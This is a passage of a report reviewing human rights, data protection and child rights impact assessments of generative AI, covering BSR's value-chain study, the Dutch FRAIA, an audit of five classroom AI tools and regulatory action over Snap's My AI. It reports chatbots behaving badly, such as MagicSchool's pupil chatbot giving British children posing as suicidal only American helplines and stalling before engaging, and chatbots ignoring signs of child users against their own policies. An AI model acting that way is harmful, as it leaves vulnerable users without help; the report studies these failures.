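| Individual user | Accepts the tool's choices without further thought | Overreliance, deliberate misuse |

An assessor who examined only the employer would find untrained staff and might recommend training. That would help this employer's applicants, but the model would still favour men in every other product built on it.

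BSR does not say how much each of the five failures in the table matters, but a company that sells an untested screening tool to the public sector surely bears more responsibility than a clerk who trusts it. BSR discusses responsibility only in general terms because responsibility varies with the facts, and says some of the acts it lists may be necessary to make the product. The study can help an assessor find the companies involved in a harm, but someone still has to decide whether each one caused it, contributed to it or is only linked to it.

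In another example, public bodies use a chatbot to advise people on health insurance and benefits, and it gives speakers of Palestinian Arabic an especially high number of false answers. The suppliers collected little text in the dialect, the model's developer tested the model in Standard Arabic, and the product's developer advertised the chatbot as intelligent in any language. The public bodies did not test it either, so people receive their benefits late. A DPIA could easily miss this, because a wrong answer about how to apply for a benefit is not a false statement about a person.

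These examples are invented. The study also mentions real events, such as a tribunal's decision that Air Canada was liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount. Neither kind of example shows how often such things happen. BSR warns that some effects are hard to measure. For example, researchers may eventually be able to count the false stories people generate with AI, but finding out how much those stories change what readers believe is much harder.

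### Who should fix the problem

BSR recommends that developers use their power as buyers to press suppliers for better data before training starts, because retraining a model is expensive. BSR also wants the five groups to exchange information, since one company often cannot solve a problem alone. To stop a chatbot from producing hate speech, for instance, the product's developer may have to update its filter, the model's developer to fine-tune the model again, and a supplier to clean its dataset. At present, a small company that buys access to a model may have no direct contact with the model's developer beyond the sale.

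If several companies have to help remedy a harm, BSR wants a single point of contact to coordinate their efforts and deal with the people affected. This would help a rejected job applicant, who otherwise has to find out which model the screening tool uses and who trained it. But companies may not volunteer for the role, because it brings work, and perhaps legal risk, that the other companies avoid.

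BSR also concludes that foundation model developers may not be able to address every risk in the model itself, and that trying to could be a mistake. For example, a chatbot for children should not write "I will kill you", but a tool for novelists may need to. Training the underlying model never to produce the phrase would make the tool less useful to novelists.

That argument is good for content whose harm depends on the setting, but much weaker for content that no setting makes acceptable, such as sexual images of children. In BSR's own example of such images, a model developer did not test how its model would respond to determined attempts to produce them. The conclusion also suits some of the companies closest to BSR. Its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and it thanks people at OpenAI and Google for their input. These ties gave BSR knowledge that an outsider would struggle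 to get, and BSR also consulted critics of the industry, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). But any finding that limits what model developers have to do deserves close scrutiny.

### Few product assessments are public

BSR has carried out more than 120 human rights assessments for technology companies, several of them on generative AI products. In the study, it writes that few such assessments of AI had been published in full before its own, but in its companion guide from the same month, it writes that none had. BSR may be counting differently in the two documents, because the study gives one example, Microsoft's assessment of its enterprise cloud and AI business. Judging by its title, that assessment covers a whole line of business, so someone who wants to know what a developer expected of a single chatbot would need a narrower document.

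Outsiders therefore know the product assessments behind BSR's study mainly through BSR's summary of their themes. They cannot check whether its six headings reflect what the assessors found, or whether a developer acted on the advice it received. If a developer publishes nothing, outsiders also cannot tell whether it commissioned a thorough assessment or none.

BSR says the industry is secretive in general because developers compete hard and are reluctant to disclose how they build their models, and because publishing details of safeguards could help people get around them. The risk of misuse justifies redacting some passages of an assessment, but hardly justifies withholding all of it.

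### The Dutch questionnaire

Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) in 2021 for the Dutch Interior Ministry. It covers algorithms ranging from simple decision rules to chatbots. In 2022 the lower house of parliament asked the government to require public bodies to complete a FRAIA before using algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, according to Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated completed FRAIAs for the ministry.

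The 2021 version has 57 questions in four parts. The first part covers why the organisation wants the algorithm, the second what data and technique the algorithm uses, and the third how staff will use the results. In the fourth part, the human rights assessment, the team identifies which rights the algorithm affects and how seriously. It then considers whether the algorithm achieves its purpose, whether the organisation could achieve that purpose with less harm, and whether the remaining harm is proportionate to the benefit.

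*Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the guide to the current version of the questionnaire, tells teams to include problems that existed before the algorithm. By contrast, the ICO's draft DPIA on Copilot covered only what Copilot added to Microsoft 365.

Their guide also gives an example of an easily overlooked harm. Some Dutch municipalities check parked cars with camera vehicles, which could not recognise a disabled person's parking card behind the windscreen. The solution was a database in which disabled drivers register their number plates. But each municipality has its own database and rules, so a disabled person who drives to several towns has to deal with each town's system. The municipalities saved work, but some of it shifted to people who already had plenty of paperwork. A DPIA would cover the database, but its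 author might well not ask who has to fill it in.

### Why the Copilot trial stopped

The AI Act did not require a FRAIA on Copilot, but SLM Rijk began one to gain experience with the method. In December 2024 it reported that it had stopped for the time being and planned to look for additional methods and for guidance from the European Commission's AI Office and the national regulator. In its memo, SLM Rijk gave no findings on any particular right and attributed the method's poor fit only to the nature and complexity of general-purpose systems.

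The current version of the questionnaire, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), gives a fuller explanation. It describes two difficulties with general-purpose and generative AI, both of which apply to Copilot.

One difficulty is that Copilot has no definite purpose, and without one a team cannot properly answer the questions on necessity and proportionality. A team assessing an algorithm that checks whether people have paid their fines can say exactly what it should do, count its mistakes and compare it with a clerk. Copilot can summarise a meeting about parking, but it can also help an official draft a letter refusing somebody a benefit. The rights at stake differ, because a poor summary may waste an hour, while a poor letter may leave somebody without an income. "Helping staff with their work" describes both uses, but it is too vague for anyone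 to say whether Copilot achieves it or whether a less harmful tool would do.

The other difficulty is that the questionnaire asks where the training data came from, whether it is good enough for the intended use, and whether it represents the people concerned. A public body that buys a finished model usually cannot answer these questions, and it does not know how the training went or what biases the model has. Microsoft could have joined the sessions on Copilot, but even a cooperative supplier could not have told the Dutch government what the government's own purpose was.

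### Assessing one use at a time

Utrecht University's new version, from February 2026, is shorter and marks the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the AI Act. For general-purpose AI, Gerards and colleagues advise teams to choose specific uses and define a separate purpose for each. They also recommend considering whether staff will start using the system for other things and how to prevent this. Teams should ask the supplier for documentation and, if possible, invite the supplier to the discussion.

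A municipality could, for example, assess Copilot only for summarising residents' objections to parking fines, with the aim of halving the time officials spend reading without losing any of the residents' arguments. It could then have Copilot summarise a hundred old objections and count the arguments missing from the summaries. If more were missing from the summaries of letters written in poor Dutch than from the others, the municipality would have found possible unequal treatment without knowing anything about the training data.

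The new version similarly shifts attention to the output. Gerards and colleagues assume that a generative model has biases, such as a tendency to draw nurses as women and builders as men. The team therefore looks for bias in the output and decides what to do about it. For a chatbot, the team can label each answer right or wrong and then ask which errors do the most harm. An algorithm that detects a fatal disease may be right in 99% of cases and still be unacceptable if the other 1% are sick people it declares healthy. Teams could confuse the two terms for errors, because in the guide's example of a paid fine, the table and the list below it attach the labels "false positive" and "false negative" to opposite errors.

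This approach takes 20 to 35 working hours for each use, before the lawyer's own work and any testing, because the questionnaire recommends that four to seven people meet for about five hours in total, with legal research in between. Ten uses of Copilot would take 200 to 350 hours if the team repeated everything, though it could reuse some of the answers. The guide does not supply the test letters, so a team that only discusses the output may end up guessing at its biases.

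The approach also misses any use that nobody puts forward. An official using Copilot to summarise objections can ask it whether a resident seems honest. The organisation can forbid this but may not be able to detect it. Small effects can also accumulate across uses that look harmless individually. A team considering each use separately might reasonably let Copilot summarise an objection, draft the reply and prepare the appeal file. But if Copilot does all three, a human may never see an argument that the first summary left out.

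A team that starts with its own use of a product will probably not look at harm done in making it. BSR's study covers the pay and conditions of people who label training data, and developers' use of artists' work without payment. A Dutch municipality can do little about either on its own. A central buyer such as SLM has more influence over suppliers and could raise these issues once for everybody.

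### What ten completed questionnaires contained

Blijden and colleagues, of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, assessed the 2021 version of the questionnaire because the new one appeared after they had finished their draft. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to take part, and five supplied a total of ten completed FRAIAs and six privacy assessments such as DPIAs. The researchers rated all 570 answers. A "complete" answer addressed every element of the question and gave reasons, a "sufficient" one covered the main elements briefly, and an "incomplete" one was missing, irrelevant or too vague.

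| Part of the FRAIA | Questions | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why: purpose, values, legal basis | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What: data and algorithm | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How: use and oversight | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

About 30% of all answers were incomplete, weighting each part by its number of questions. "Other" mostly means the researchers could not read the answer, because some organisations had saved the form as a PDF whose text boxes no longer scrolled.

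The ten documents varied widely in quality, which the averages don't show. Four were of high quality, with most questions answered fully and with reasons. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

Some documents lacked basic information. Three left unclear what problem the algorithm should solve, which is also an obstacle with general-purpose systems. Four did not adequately explain the legal basis, and six did not explain who would be responsible once the algorithm was finished. Other responses answered a different question from the one on the form. When asked how good their data was, some teams named the person who checks it but not what that person had found. When asked how open they could be about the algorithm, several answered "very open".

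The questions on bias caused particular confusion, partly because the form did not explain the term. Some teams wrote about the quality of their data, others listed the indicators the algorithm uses, and others discussed discrimination. Accurate data can still be biased. For instance, a complete and correct record of whom the police stopped last year reflects officers' choices about whom to stop. The guide to the new version explains bias with examples, but most of the organisations had already found the old explanations too long.

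### The human rights questions

The quality of the answers varied most in the fourth part, which every organisation found the hardest. The best documents named each right and the relevant legal provision, and considered the affected person's perspective. They also gave evidence that the algorithm would work and compared it with other options, including not using technology at all.

In the weaker documents, the necessity test was the part teams most often left incomplete, mainly because they had not looked into alternatives or ways to limit the harm. Some argued that the algorithm was effective because it was better than the previous way of working, but an algorithm can be better and still not achieve its purpose. If a clerk finds 10% of fraud cases and an algorithm finds 15%, the algorithm still misses most of the fraud and may wrongly accuse many more people.

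Earlier errors also led to later ones. A team that had not established which rights were at stake, or how seriously the algorithm affected them, could not weigh those effects against the benefits at the end of the assessment.

Blijden and colleagues see lack of expertise as a likely cause. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to consult an outside specialist. Several hired facilitators, who mostly kept the discussion on track and did not help with the substance. Bringing together lawyers, data specialists and managers worked reasonably well for the earlier parts. In the fourth part, participants tended to argue from the interests of their own department, and the discussion sometimes turned quickly to the rights that the algorithm would benefit. BSR's rule that benefits do not cancel out harm might have helped, although the FRAIA does eventually require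 teams to weigh the two.

Nobody routinely represented the people affected, and some organisations said they did not know how to involve them. Gerards and colleagues suggest inviting interest groups or residents' representatives, or consulting them separately, and mention the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method as one way to do so. A facilitator could also ask one participant to argue as a resident who has just received a refusal letter. This would be a poor substitute for asking residents, but it would cost nothing.

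The privacy assessments were much more consistent. All six were reasonable to excellent, and staff nearly always gave full reasons, even where the same organisation had completed its FRAIA hastily. Staff could therefore write a careful assessment when they knew what it should contain. They had years of practice with DPIAs and could consult guidance from the Dutch regulator and the EDPB. For the human rights questions, they had few examples and did not know when an answer was good enough.

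In December 2025, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. Blijden and colleagues cite it to explain that such an assessment also covers harm that does not come from processing data, the area the Dutch teams were least familiar with. The researchers recommend that the ministry develop guidelines and sample answers, preferably for specific fields such as education and fraud, and put more emphasis on the fourth part.

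### How far the evaluation can be trusted

The sample is small, and the organisations volunteered, perhaps because they cared about the subject or were proud of their work. If so, the average Dutch FRAIA would be worse than those in the sample. The researchers warn against drawing any general conclusion. They also do not report having two people rate the same answers independently, so it is unclear how much the results depend on who did the rating.

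The evaluation provides only indirect evidence about generative AI. The ten algorithms ranged from simple decision trees to generative systems, but the researchers did not report results for each type because they had promised not to identify the organisations. Some of the weaknesses, such as the missing human rights lawyer, would affect an assessment of a chatbot just as much, and others, such as unanswered questions about training data, would probably be worse.

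The researchers also checked only whether the answers addressed the questions, not whether they were accurate. They would have rated a detailed, well-argued account of an algorithm "complete" even if the algorithm worked quite differently in practice. The ICO's approval of Snap's fifth DPIA had much the same limitation, because the ICO did not test the chatbot. This hardly matters for the six weak documents, which left out answers, but the four good ones may also contain errors that nobody has looked for.

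### What the discussions achieved

All five organisations told Blijden and colleagues that the FRAIA had started a useful ethical discussion and made staff more aware of what algorithms can do to people. Such discussions had been rare or absent before. An earlier study of 15 FRAIA processes, published in 2024, similarly found that participants were sceptical beforehand and pleasantly surprised afterwards. Some of the organisations have since begun to recruit data ethicists.

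The researchers warn against judging a FRAIA by the document alone. Valuable points from the sessions were not always recorded in the form, and a flawless form may be the work of one specialist in an organisation where nobody else has considered the issues. They also see some value in slowness, since disagreement and delay can be part of careful thought. The assessments took between one week and a year and a half.

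This evidence comes from people who had spent a lot of time in the sessions and may have wanted to believe it was worthwhile. A better discussion also may not lead to a better decision. Some participants did not know who the finished document was for or how it should influence the decision on the algorithm. The current version of the questionnaire ends with advice to the responsible official, who decides whether to accept the remaining risks. Unlike a DPIA, the FRAIA never requires the organisation to consult a regulator, even if the risk stays high.

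The organisations also found the FRAIA most useful while they could still change the algorithm. For systems already in use, it felt like catching up on work that should have been done earlier, and the participants had often not been involved in the original choices. Public bodies that buy a finished product such as Copilot have mostly missed the stage when they could change the algorithm.

The researchers' interview questions included whether an organisation had ever carried out a FRAIA and then concluded that it could not use the algorithm, but the evaluation does not report the answers. One clear case would be better evidence of the method's value than participants' satisfaction.

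## Child rights audits of generative AI used in schools

The Dutch teams rarely heard from the people their algorithms affected. Pupils have even less say over the software they use, since they can hardly refuse a tool that a teacher sets for homework. In *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) assessed five generative AI products that British children use for learning against the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They did the work for the Digital Futures for Children centre, run jointly by the London School of Economics (LSE) and 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online and funded the audit.

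The researchers covered much the same questions as a CRIA does, but from outside the companies and about finished products, so their results don't show whether developers carry out CRIAs. They raise that issue only for Copilot, noting that Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would lower the minimum age from 18 to 13 but published no CRIA on the change.

### How the researchers chose and tested the tools

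Nobody keeps an official list of the AI tools in British schools, and when the work began in November 2024 there was little evidence of their use in classrooms. The researchers asked teachers, privacy engineers and other specialists what they saw in use. They kept to products for which they could find some evidence to check the companies' claims against, and chose five very different ones:

- Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Its makers intend it mainly for entertainment, but children also use it for creative writing, language practice and emotional support.
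- Grammarly, a writing assistant that corrects and generates text, and also tries to detect text written by AI.
- MagicSchool AI, a platform with over 80 tools for teachers and over 50 for pupils, including chatbots.
- Microsoft Copilot.
- Mind's Eye, an app from the company Smartbox that lets disabled people make pictures by selecting words, if necessary with their eyes.

For each product, the auditors read the privacy policy, the terms of service and the marketing, and searched for independent research. They then opened accounts as children and tried the product. In the browser, they used Ghostery, which lists the tracking companies present on a web page. They ran these checks in December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated them in August 2025.

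They also held a workshop with young people aged 14 to 21 from a 5Rights network. The participants' first thoughts about AI in education included being accused of cheating, and they struggled to recognise the AI already in their schools' software. The workshop covered AI in education generally, and adults tested the products. One test account was for a fictional Year 2 pupil, aged six or seven, but no real child of that age took part.

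The criteria were 18 articles or pairs of articles of the Convention, as the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child interpreted them for the digital world in 2021. Each product received one of four ratings on each criterion.

| Tool | Right supported | Mixed | Right not realised or infringed | Not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 0 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Grammarly | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
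| MagicSchool AI | 0 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Mind's Eye | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The most common rating was "not enough evidence", which accounted for 35 of the 90 ratings. All five products received the worst rating on privacy, exploitation, remedies and knowledge of one's rights. The totals don't rank the products, because one fault can count several times. For example, a product without a complaints form that a child can understand may fail on both remedies and knowledge of rights.

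### MagicSchool AI: American helplines and advertising trackers

The most alarming result came from MagicSchool AI's support chatbot for pupils, which the researchers tested in February and July 2025 by posing as British children with suicidal thoughts. The chatbot gave them only American emergency numbers. Later it refused to engage until they had asked several times, and it gave British numbers only after they corrected it. MagicSchool AI doesn't alert teachers in such cases, so a teacher would have to find the conversation in the summaries.

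A review limited to data protection could easily miss a wrong telephone number in one of the chatbot's answers. It would have been more likely to catch another answer, which said that conversations were "private" even though the school can read them.

The researchers also found advertising and analytics cookies switched on by default for a 12-year-old's account, contrary to the company's privacy policy. The trackers included Amazon, Google Ads and Intercom. When the researchers followed Intercom's connections in Ghostery, they reached erotic and "friend finder" websites, and concluded that advertisers from such sites were tracking the child.

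The finding about default cookies is solid, since anyone can open an account and check. The conclusion about adult websites is weaker, because a tracking company may have both a school platform and an adult website as customers without passing data between them. The researchers acknowledge that tools like Ghostery give only a limited view of what happens to data. To settle the matter, they would have needed a recording of what each tracker sent, like the one the Dutch testers made for Copilot, and an explanation from Intercom of what it did with the data.

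The publicity left out that caution. LSE's press release, *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), begins by saying that adult advertisers track young users of Grammarly and Character.AI, although the audit reports such tracking only for MagicSchool AI. The release came out a week before the House of Lords was due to debate amendments on classroom technology, some tabled by 5Rights' honorary president, Beeban Kidron. Peers raised the findings in the debate, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights and the Digital Futures for Children Centre drives transformation in EdTech*. This does not make the helpline test less reliable, but it is a reason to read the audit as well as the headline.

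Teachers report that MagicSchool AI saves them time on lesson plans and helps them adapt material for pupils of different abilities. The company credits its product with a 28% improvement in the number of pupils meeting literacy expectations in one American school district, but doesn't cite a study that separates the software's effect from other causes.

In *MagicSchool's Commitment to Safety and Privacy*, the company's chief executive, Khan (2024), had announced a 93% privacy rating from Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families. A product can do well in one review and badly in another if the reviewers look at different things, such as written policies in one and a live account in the other. Common Sense Media (2025) later assessed the risks of MagicSchool and three similar assistants for teachers. It found benefits, and moderate risks where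 schools used them without proper training and oversight. The audit's worst findings concern the pupils' chatbot, so both results can be right.

### Grammarly, Character.AI, Copilot and Mind's Eye

Grammarly's chatbot passed the test that MagicSchool AI's had failed. When a user presented as a child mentioned dark thoughts and asked for urgent help, it gave British emergency numbers and suggested talking to a trusted adult. Independent evidence also suggests that Grammarly helps people who write in a second language, and in one study its users outperformed a control group. However, most of this research concerns university students and Grammarly's older correction features.

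The researchers complained mainly about tracking and accusations of cheating. Grammarly promises not to use data from education accounts for commercial purposes, but the researchers found trackers for Facebook, LinkedIn Ads and Google's marketing platform in such an account, even after they had opted out. How Grammarly handles data also depends on where a child signed up. If a pupil opened an account in Türkiye and then moved to Britain, Grammarly would keep using the pupil's data for its own purposes, including training, until somebody changed the setting.

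Grammarly markets its AI detector as a way to verify that work is authentic, but warns teachers not to rely on it alone. The researchers did not measure how often the detector is wrong. They cite other studies on how unreliable such detectors are, and describe a hypothetical 14-year-old with dyslexia who uses Grammarly to correct an essay and is then suspected of using AI to write it. A DPIA could cover this as inaccurate personal data if its author considered what a teacher does with the score.

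For Character.AI, the researchers relied far more on second-hand evidence from press investigations, user reviews and legal complaints, including one over a teenager's suicide. They say the product's simulated empathy can make it hard for children to stop talking to it, a risk that Snap had also named in its DPIA for My AI. The evidence of educational benefit consists mostly of anecdotes, such as pupils rehearsing difficult conversations or role-playing with historical characters. The researchers still point out that shutting children out would restrict their freedom of expression, which the Convention protects as well as their safety. An assessment that considered only harm would not have to weigh the two.

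Much of the audit's case against Copilot comes from the Dutch DPIA, which did not cover minors. The researchers mistakenly attribute SURF's advice against Copilot to the Dutch data protection regulator, and SURF withdrew that advice a month after the audit appeared. The researchers' own tests found advertising trackers, including Google's, when a child's account visited the Copilot website, but this doesn't show what happens inside Word under a school's licence.

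When a filter blocks an answer, Copilot typically replies that it can't answer and doesn't mention the filter. The Dutch had noticed this problem, and the audit adds a child's view of it: a child may conclude that the question was stupid, where an adult may guess the reason. But Copilot can also simplify difficult texts and help pupils who are still learning English. In a study of 19 blind and visually impaired people, such tools helped with writing and image descriptions, but the participants had to keep checking the output for errors.

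Copilot's rating on exploitation shows how coarse the four ratings are. The researchers write that Microsoft does not seem to sell pupils' data for advertising or train its models on it. They object to unsolicited emails and the tracking of pupils' activity, and give Copilot the worst rating, the same as MagicSchool AI. An HRIA would separate the two cases by rating how serious the harm is and how many children it affects.

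Mind's Eye received three of the audit's four "supported" ratings, for expression, play and the rights of disabled children. In a Scottish project, teenagers with complex needs said it let them show their interests and play with ideas of who they are. It also failed in ways that matter more when a child has few other ways to express themselves. When one boy wanted the word "kick", for a ball, it offered him only "kill" or "kiss", and he lost his enthusiasm. A neutral prompt produced pictures of sad, white children. Smartbox's privacy policy allows the company to share children's data with related companies in the EU and the United States without saying why.

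Surveys would probably miss the boy's frustration. The researchers note that satisfaction figures for such products generally come from the adults and institutions that buy them, and a child who can't easily speak may be unable to say that a picture is wrong.

### Whether the companies consulted children

The audit's summary states that children's perspectives were "largely excluded" from the design, governance and evaluation of all five products. The detailed ratings are more cautious, as every product received "not enough evidence" on Article 12, the right to be heard. The researchers call for evidence on whether the companies take children's views into account at all.

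The cautious version is better supported, because an outsider can establish that a company has published nothing about consulting children, but not that it never consulted them. Still, a company that had carried out a proper child rights impact assessment (CRIA) could easily settle the question.

Neither the audit nor the press release includes replies from the five companies. The researchers invite comments and promise to update the report if anyone tells them about relevant changes, but it would have been better to ask the companies before publication. Microsoft explained to the Dutch assessors why some fields in its answer to an access request were empty, and Intercom or MagicSchool might have confirmed or corrected the claim about adult websites.

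Microsoft has since made commitments on AI in schools in the United States, though not in response to the audit. Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, reported in December 2026 that school districts can add privacy and safety terms drawn up by a teachers' union to their contracts with Microsoft. The terms ban training AI on pupils' data and chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment, and they let districts seek damages. Anthropic has also adopted them. About two dozen districts had expressed interest by then. A campaigning parent in New York called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because she thought they did too little about the effects on learning and wellbeing. British pupils will not benefit from the terms unless British schools obtain similar ones.

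### How much a few tests can prove

MagicSchool AI's chatbot failed users presented as suicidal children in two separate months, but the audit, like the Dutch tests of Copilot, gives no failure rate. Good results are even harder to interpret, because if Grammarly's chatbot gave a dangerous answer to one child in five, it would still pass a single test four times out of five.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested a narrower question more systematically, examining whether popular chatbots act on signs that a user is a child. The chatbots could estimate age but did nothing when they identified children, contrary to their developers' own policies. The researchers also built a working chatbot that responds to such signs, showing that a technical solution is possible. A study like this can't show whether a chatbot helps children learn, and it would not have uncovered the case of the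 boy looking for "kick".

Effects on learning take the longest to measure, and an audit lasting a few months cannot measure them. LSE's *Researchers find major gaps in evidence on educational technology in schools* (2026) describes a later review by the same centre, which drew on 56 research reviews covering more than 2,100 studies of educational technology in general. The centre found that technology can improve learning when schools use it well, but that the research focused on academic results and covered wellbeing, motivation and confidence much less. Only seven of the 56 reviews included British studies, and only four focused on pupils with special needs.

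Companies have done little to fill this gap for AI. Apfel reported in *Study* in September 2026 that only one of ten suppliers of teaching materials had independent evidence that its AI features improve learning. The audit therefore had little basis for a firmer rating on education than the "mixed" it gave all five products.

### The same tools under the Age Appropriate Design Code

Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone also assessed the five products against the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code (the ICO's Children's code). Their MediaLaws article, *(Un)fairness by design*, presents the results as work in progress and reports that none of the products fully met the code's 15 standards.

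The new criteria are narrower and easier to test. An assessor can open a new account to check whether privacy settings are high by default, but has to weigh benefits against harms to decide whether a chatbot serves a child's best interests. The code also carries more legal weight with companies, because it explains duties under data protection law that the ICO can enforce. However, the ratings are still the opinion of three academics, and only the regulator or a court can decide that a company broke the law.

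Assessing the tools against the code misses most of their benefits. In a first version of this assessment, which the researchers attached to the 2025 audit, Mind's Eye violated 11 of the 15 standards and met only one, on detrimental use of data, although it had been the best of the five tools under the Convention. Character.AI's only positive rating in either assessment was for parental controls. The code also barely covers whether an AI detector is accurate or whether a pupil learns anything.

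The researchers try to address some of these gaps through the UK GDPR's fairness principle. They argue that a company can have a legal basis and a child-friendly privacy notice and still use data in ways a child would never expect. Since pupils can rarely refuse a tool their school has chosen, the researchers want companies and schools to show that using the data serves the children. This goes further than the necessity test in an ordinary DPIA, where the purpose may be the company's own.

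The ratings also changed because the researchers changed how they treated missing information. The 2025 version had no separate rating for it, and classed all five products as violating the standards on geolocation and on connected toys and devices. The newer table uses a question mark where public information is insufficient. All five products now have a question mark for geolocation, and four have one for connected toys and devices. Question marks make up 22 of the 75 ratings, so some of the earlier "violations" were probably gaps in the evidence.

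Four of the question marks are for the standard on DPIAs, because the researchers read everything the companies had published and still could not tell whether four of the five met it. A parent or head teacher would not be able to tell from that material either.

### The Scottish Government's assessment

The Scottish Parliament's *United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act* (2024) requires ministers to prepare and publish a child rights assessment for strategic decisions about children's rights and wellbeing. It does not place this duty on companies that sell AI to schools.

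Scottish Government officials signed off such an assessment in January 2026 for new schools guidance that the government had developed with Scotland's largest teaching union. The assessment, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education*, cites the audit as one of four pieces of existing research. The other three gathered the views of children and young people. The officials summarised the audit in a paragraph, quoting its findings on opaque data practices and adult websites, and concluded that these risks reinforced the need for guidance. They did not name the five products or discuss their ratings.

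The assessment predicts that the guidance will have a positive effect on 12 articles of the Convention and a negative effect on none. It rates the rest as neutral, including Article 32 on economic exploitation and Articles 40 to 42, which the audit applied to remedies and knowledge of rights. Article 36, on other forms of exploitation, appears in both the positive and neutral lists.

The contrast with the audit is smaller than it looks, because the audit rated products, whereas the officials were rating guidance about them. Guidance that warns teachers about a product can be good for children even if the product is bad for them. But most of the positive ratings rest on what the guidance tells schools to do. The privacy rating, for example, is positive because the guidance says schools must protect privacy. The guidance is not binding, and the officials did not examine how many schools would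 follow it. They also did not consider whether official examples of acceptable uses might lead schools to use AI more, a possible negative effect. They stated that no gaps in the evidence prevented them from determining the impact, although the audit they cited had lacked the evidence for more than a third of its ratings.

Consultation nevertheless changed the guidance. Work on it began in June 2025 and the assessment did not start until November, when outside organisations already had a draft, but there was still time to revise it. The government added an answer to the question of what to do if a child objects to using AI, and a reference to AI's effect on the environment, which children had raised in the research. It also removed all references to chatbots after the Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland expressed concern about them.

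That last change removed official encouragement for schools to use chatbots in class, but it also left the guidance with no advice on chatbots for teachers whose pupils already use them at home.

For the assessment, the government drew on four research reports, including the audit, as well as discussions with 70 children and young people and comments from many organisations. 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures* counts only the reports when it calls the audit "one of only four pieces of evidence" behind the assessment. Apart from the general case for having guidance, no change in the text can be traced to the audit alone.

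The Scottish Government's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools*, leaves the assessment of actual products to others. It is meant to help schools and councils decide for themselves, and it says that somebody must evaluate AI tools and their makers to ensure that they uphold pupils' rights. Much of this work will fall to councils because they are the controllers for pupils' data, but few of them could repeat what three specialists did over several months.

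### UNICEF's toolbox for companies

UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* offers companies a ready-made method for carrying out a child rights impact assessment (CRIA). The free materials, called the D-CRIA Toolbox, were released in 2025 for companies that develop, deploy or use digital technology, including AI. Assessors enter impacts step by step in the main spreadsheet, which then generates some of the results automatically. The toolbox also includes a quick introduction, slides for persuading colleagues, and advice on involving children. UNICEF's *Guidance for Assessors* explains how to turn findings into statements about impact and gives sample recommendations for reducing harm.

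The toolbox grew out of an earlier one for mobile phone operators, and the company example that UNICEF links to is also from that industry. In it, the telecommunications group Millicom assessed its own policies and processes. No completed D-CRIA of a generative AI product appears to be public. Companies may have completed one without publishing it, or they may assess risks to children in other ways. In a review for UNICEF, BSR found that companies also assess these risks in human rights assessments, compliance programmes and routine product reviews.

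5Rights Foundation (2024) calls the CRIA "a highly valuable but underused tool" and expects it to be most useful when companies use it at the start of development. For a chatbot already in schools, a CRIA by the developer would still add evidence that Atabey and colleagues could not obtain. For example, MagicSchool could search its records for British pupils who mentioned suicide and count how many received an American telephone number.

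## Assessments compared with harms that later came to light

An impact assessment is partly a forecast, so one way to judge it is to compare it with what happened. At least part of that comparison is possible for five products: Snap's My AI, the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, the chatbot Grok on the social network X, and Microsoft 365 Copilot. For each product, this section covers whether the law required an assessment, whether the company made one before launch, whether the assessment included the harm, how the harm was rated, and what happened afterwards.

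The evidence about the harms varies in strength. A regulator's decision contains findings, although a court may overturn them. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and a settlement leaves them undecided. A regulator that opens an investigation has suspicions but no findings yet.

### American action over My AI

The ICO made Snap's assessment the best known of the five. Before the launch, the assessment recorded a high risk to teenagers, which Snap says was a mistake. The fifth version, nine months later, listed content unsuitable for teenagers as a probable harm and rated the remaining risk as medium. US authorities have since accused Snap of causing much the same harm.

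In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Department of Justice. According to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), the investigation began as a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement, and it gave the agency "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to do so. This is the threshold for bringing a complaint, and it does not require proof of a violation.

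Two commissioners opposed the decision, and the complaint is not public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). Outsiders therefore cannot compare the FTC's claims with Snap's DPIA. In objecting to the announcement, Ferguson (2025) pointed out in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* that the FTC normally keeps such referrals secret until someone files the complaint in court. No federal lawsuit over My AI appears to have followed.

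Two states have sued and given more detail. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Snapchat For Unleashing Experimental AI Technology On Young Users* (2025) announced the first suit in June 2025. Snap tried to stop it by suing Utah in federal court, but a judge dismissed that case in March 2026, according to MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026). The judge found that Utah had not acted in bad faith, which does not establish that its allegations are true.

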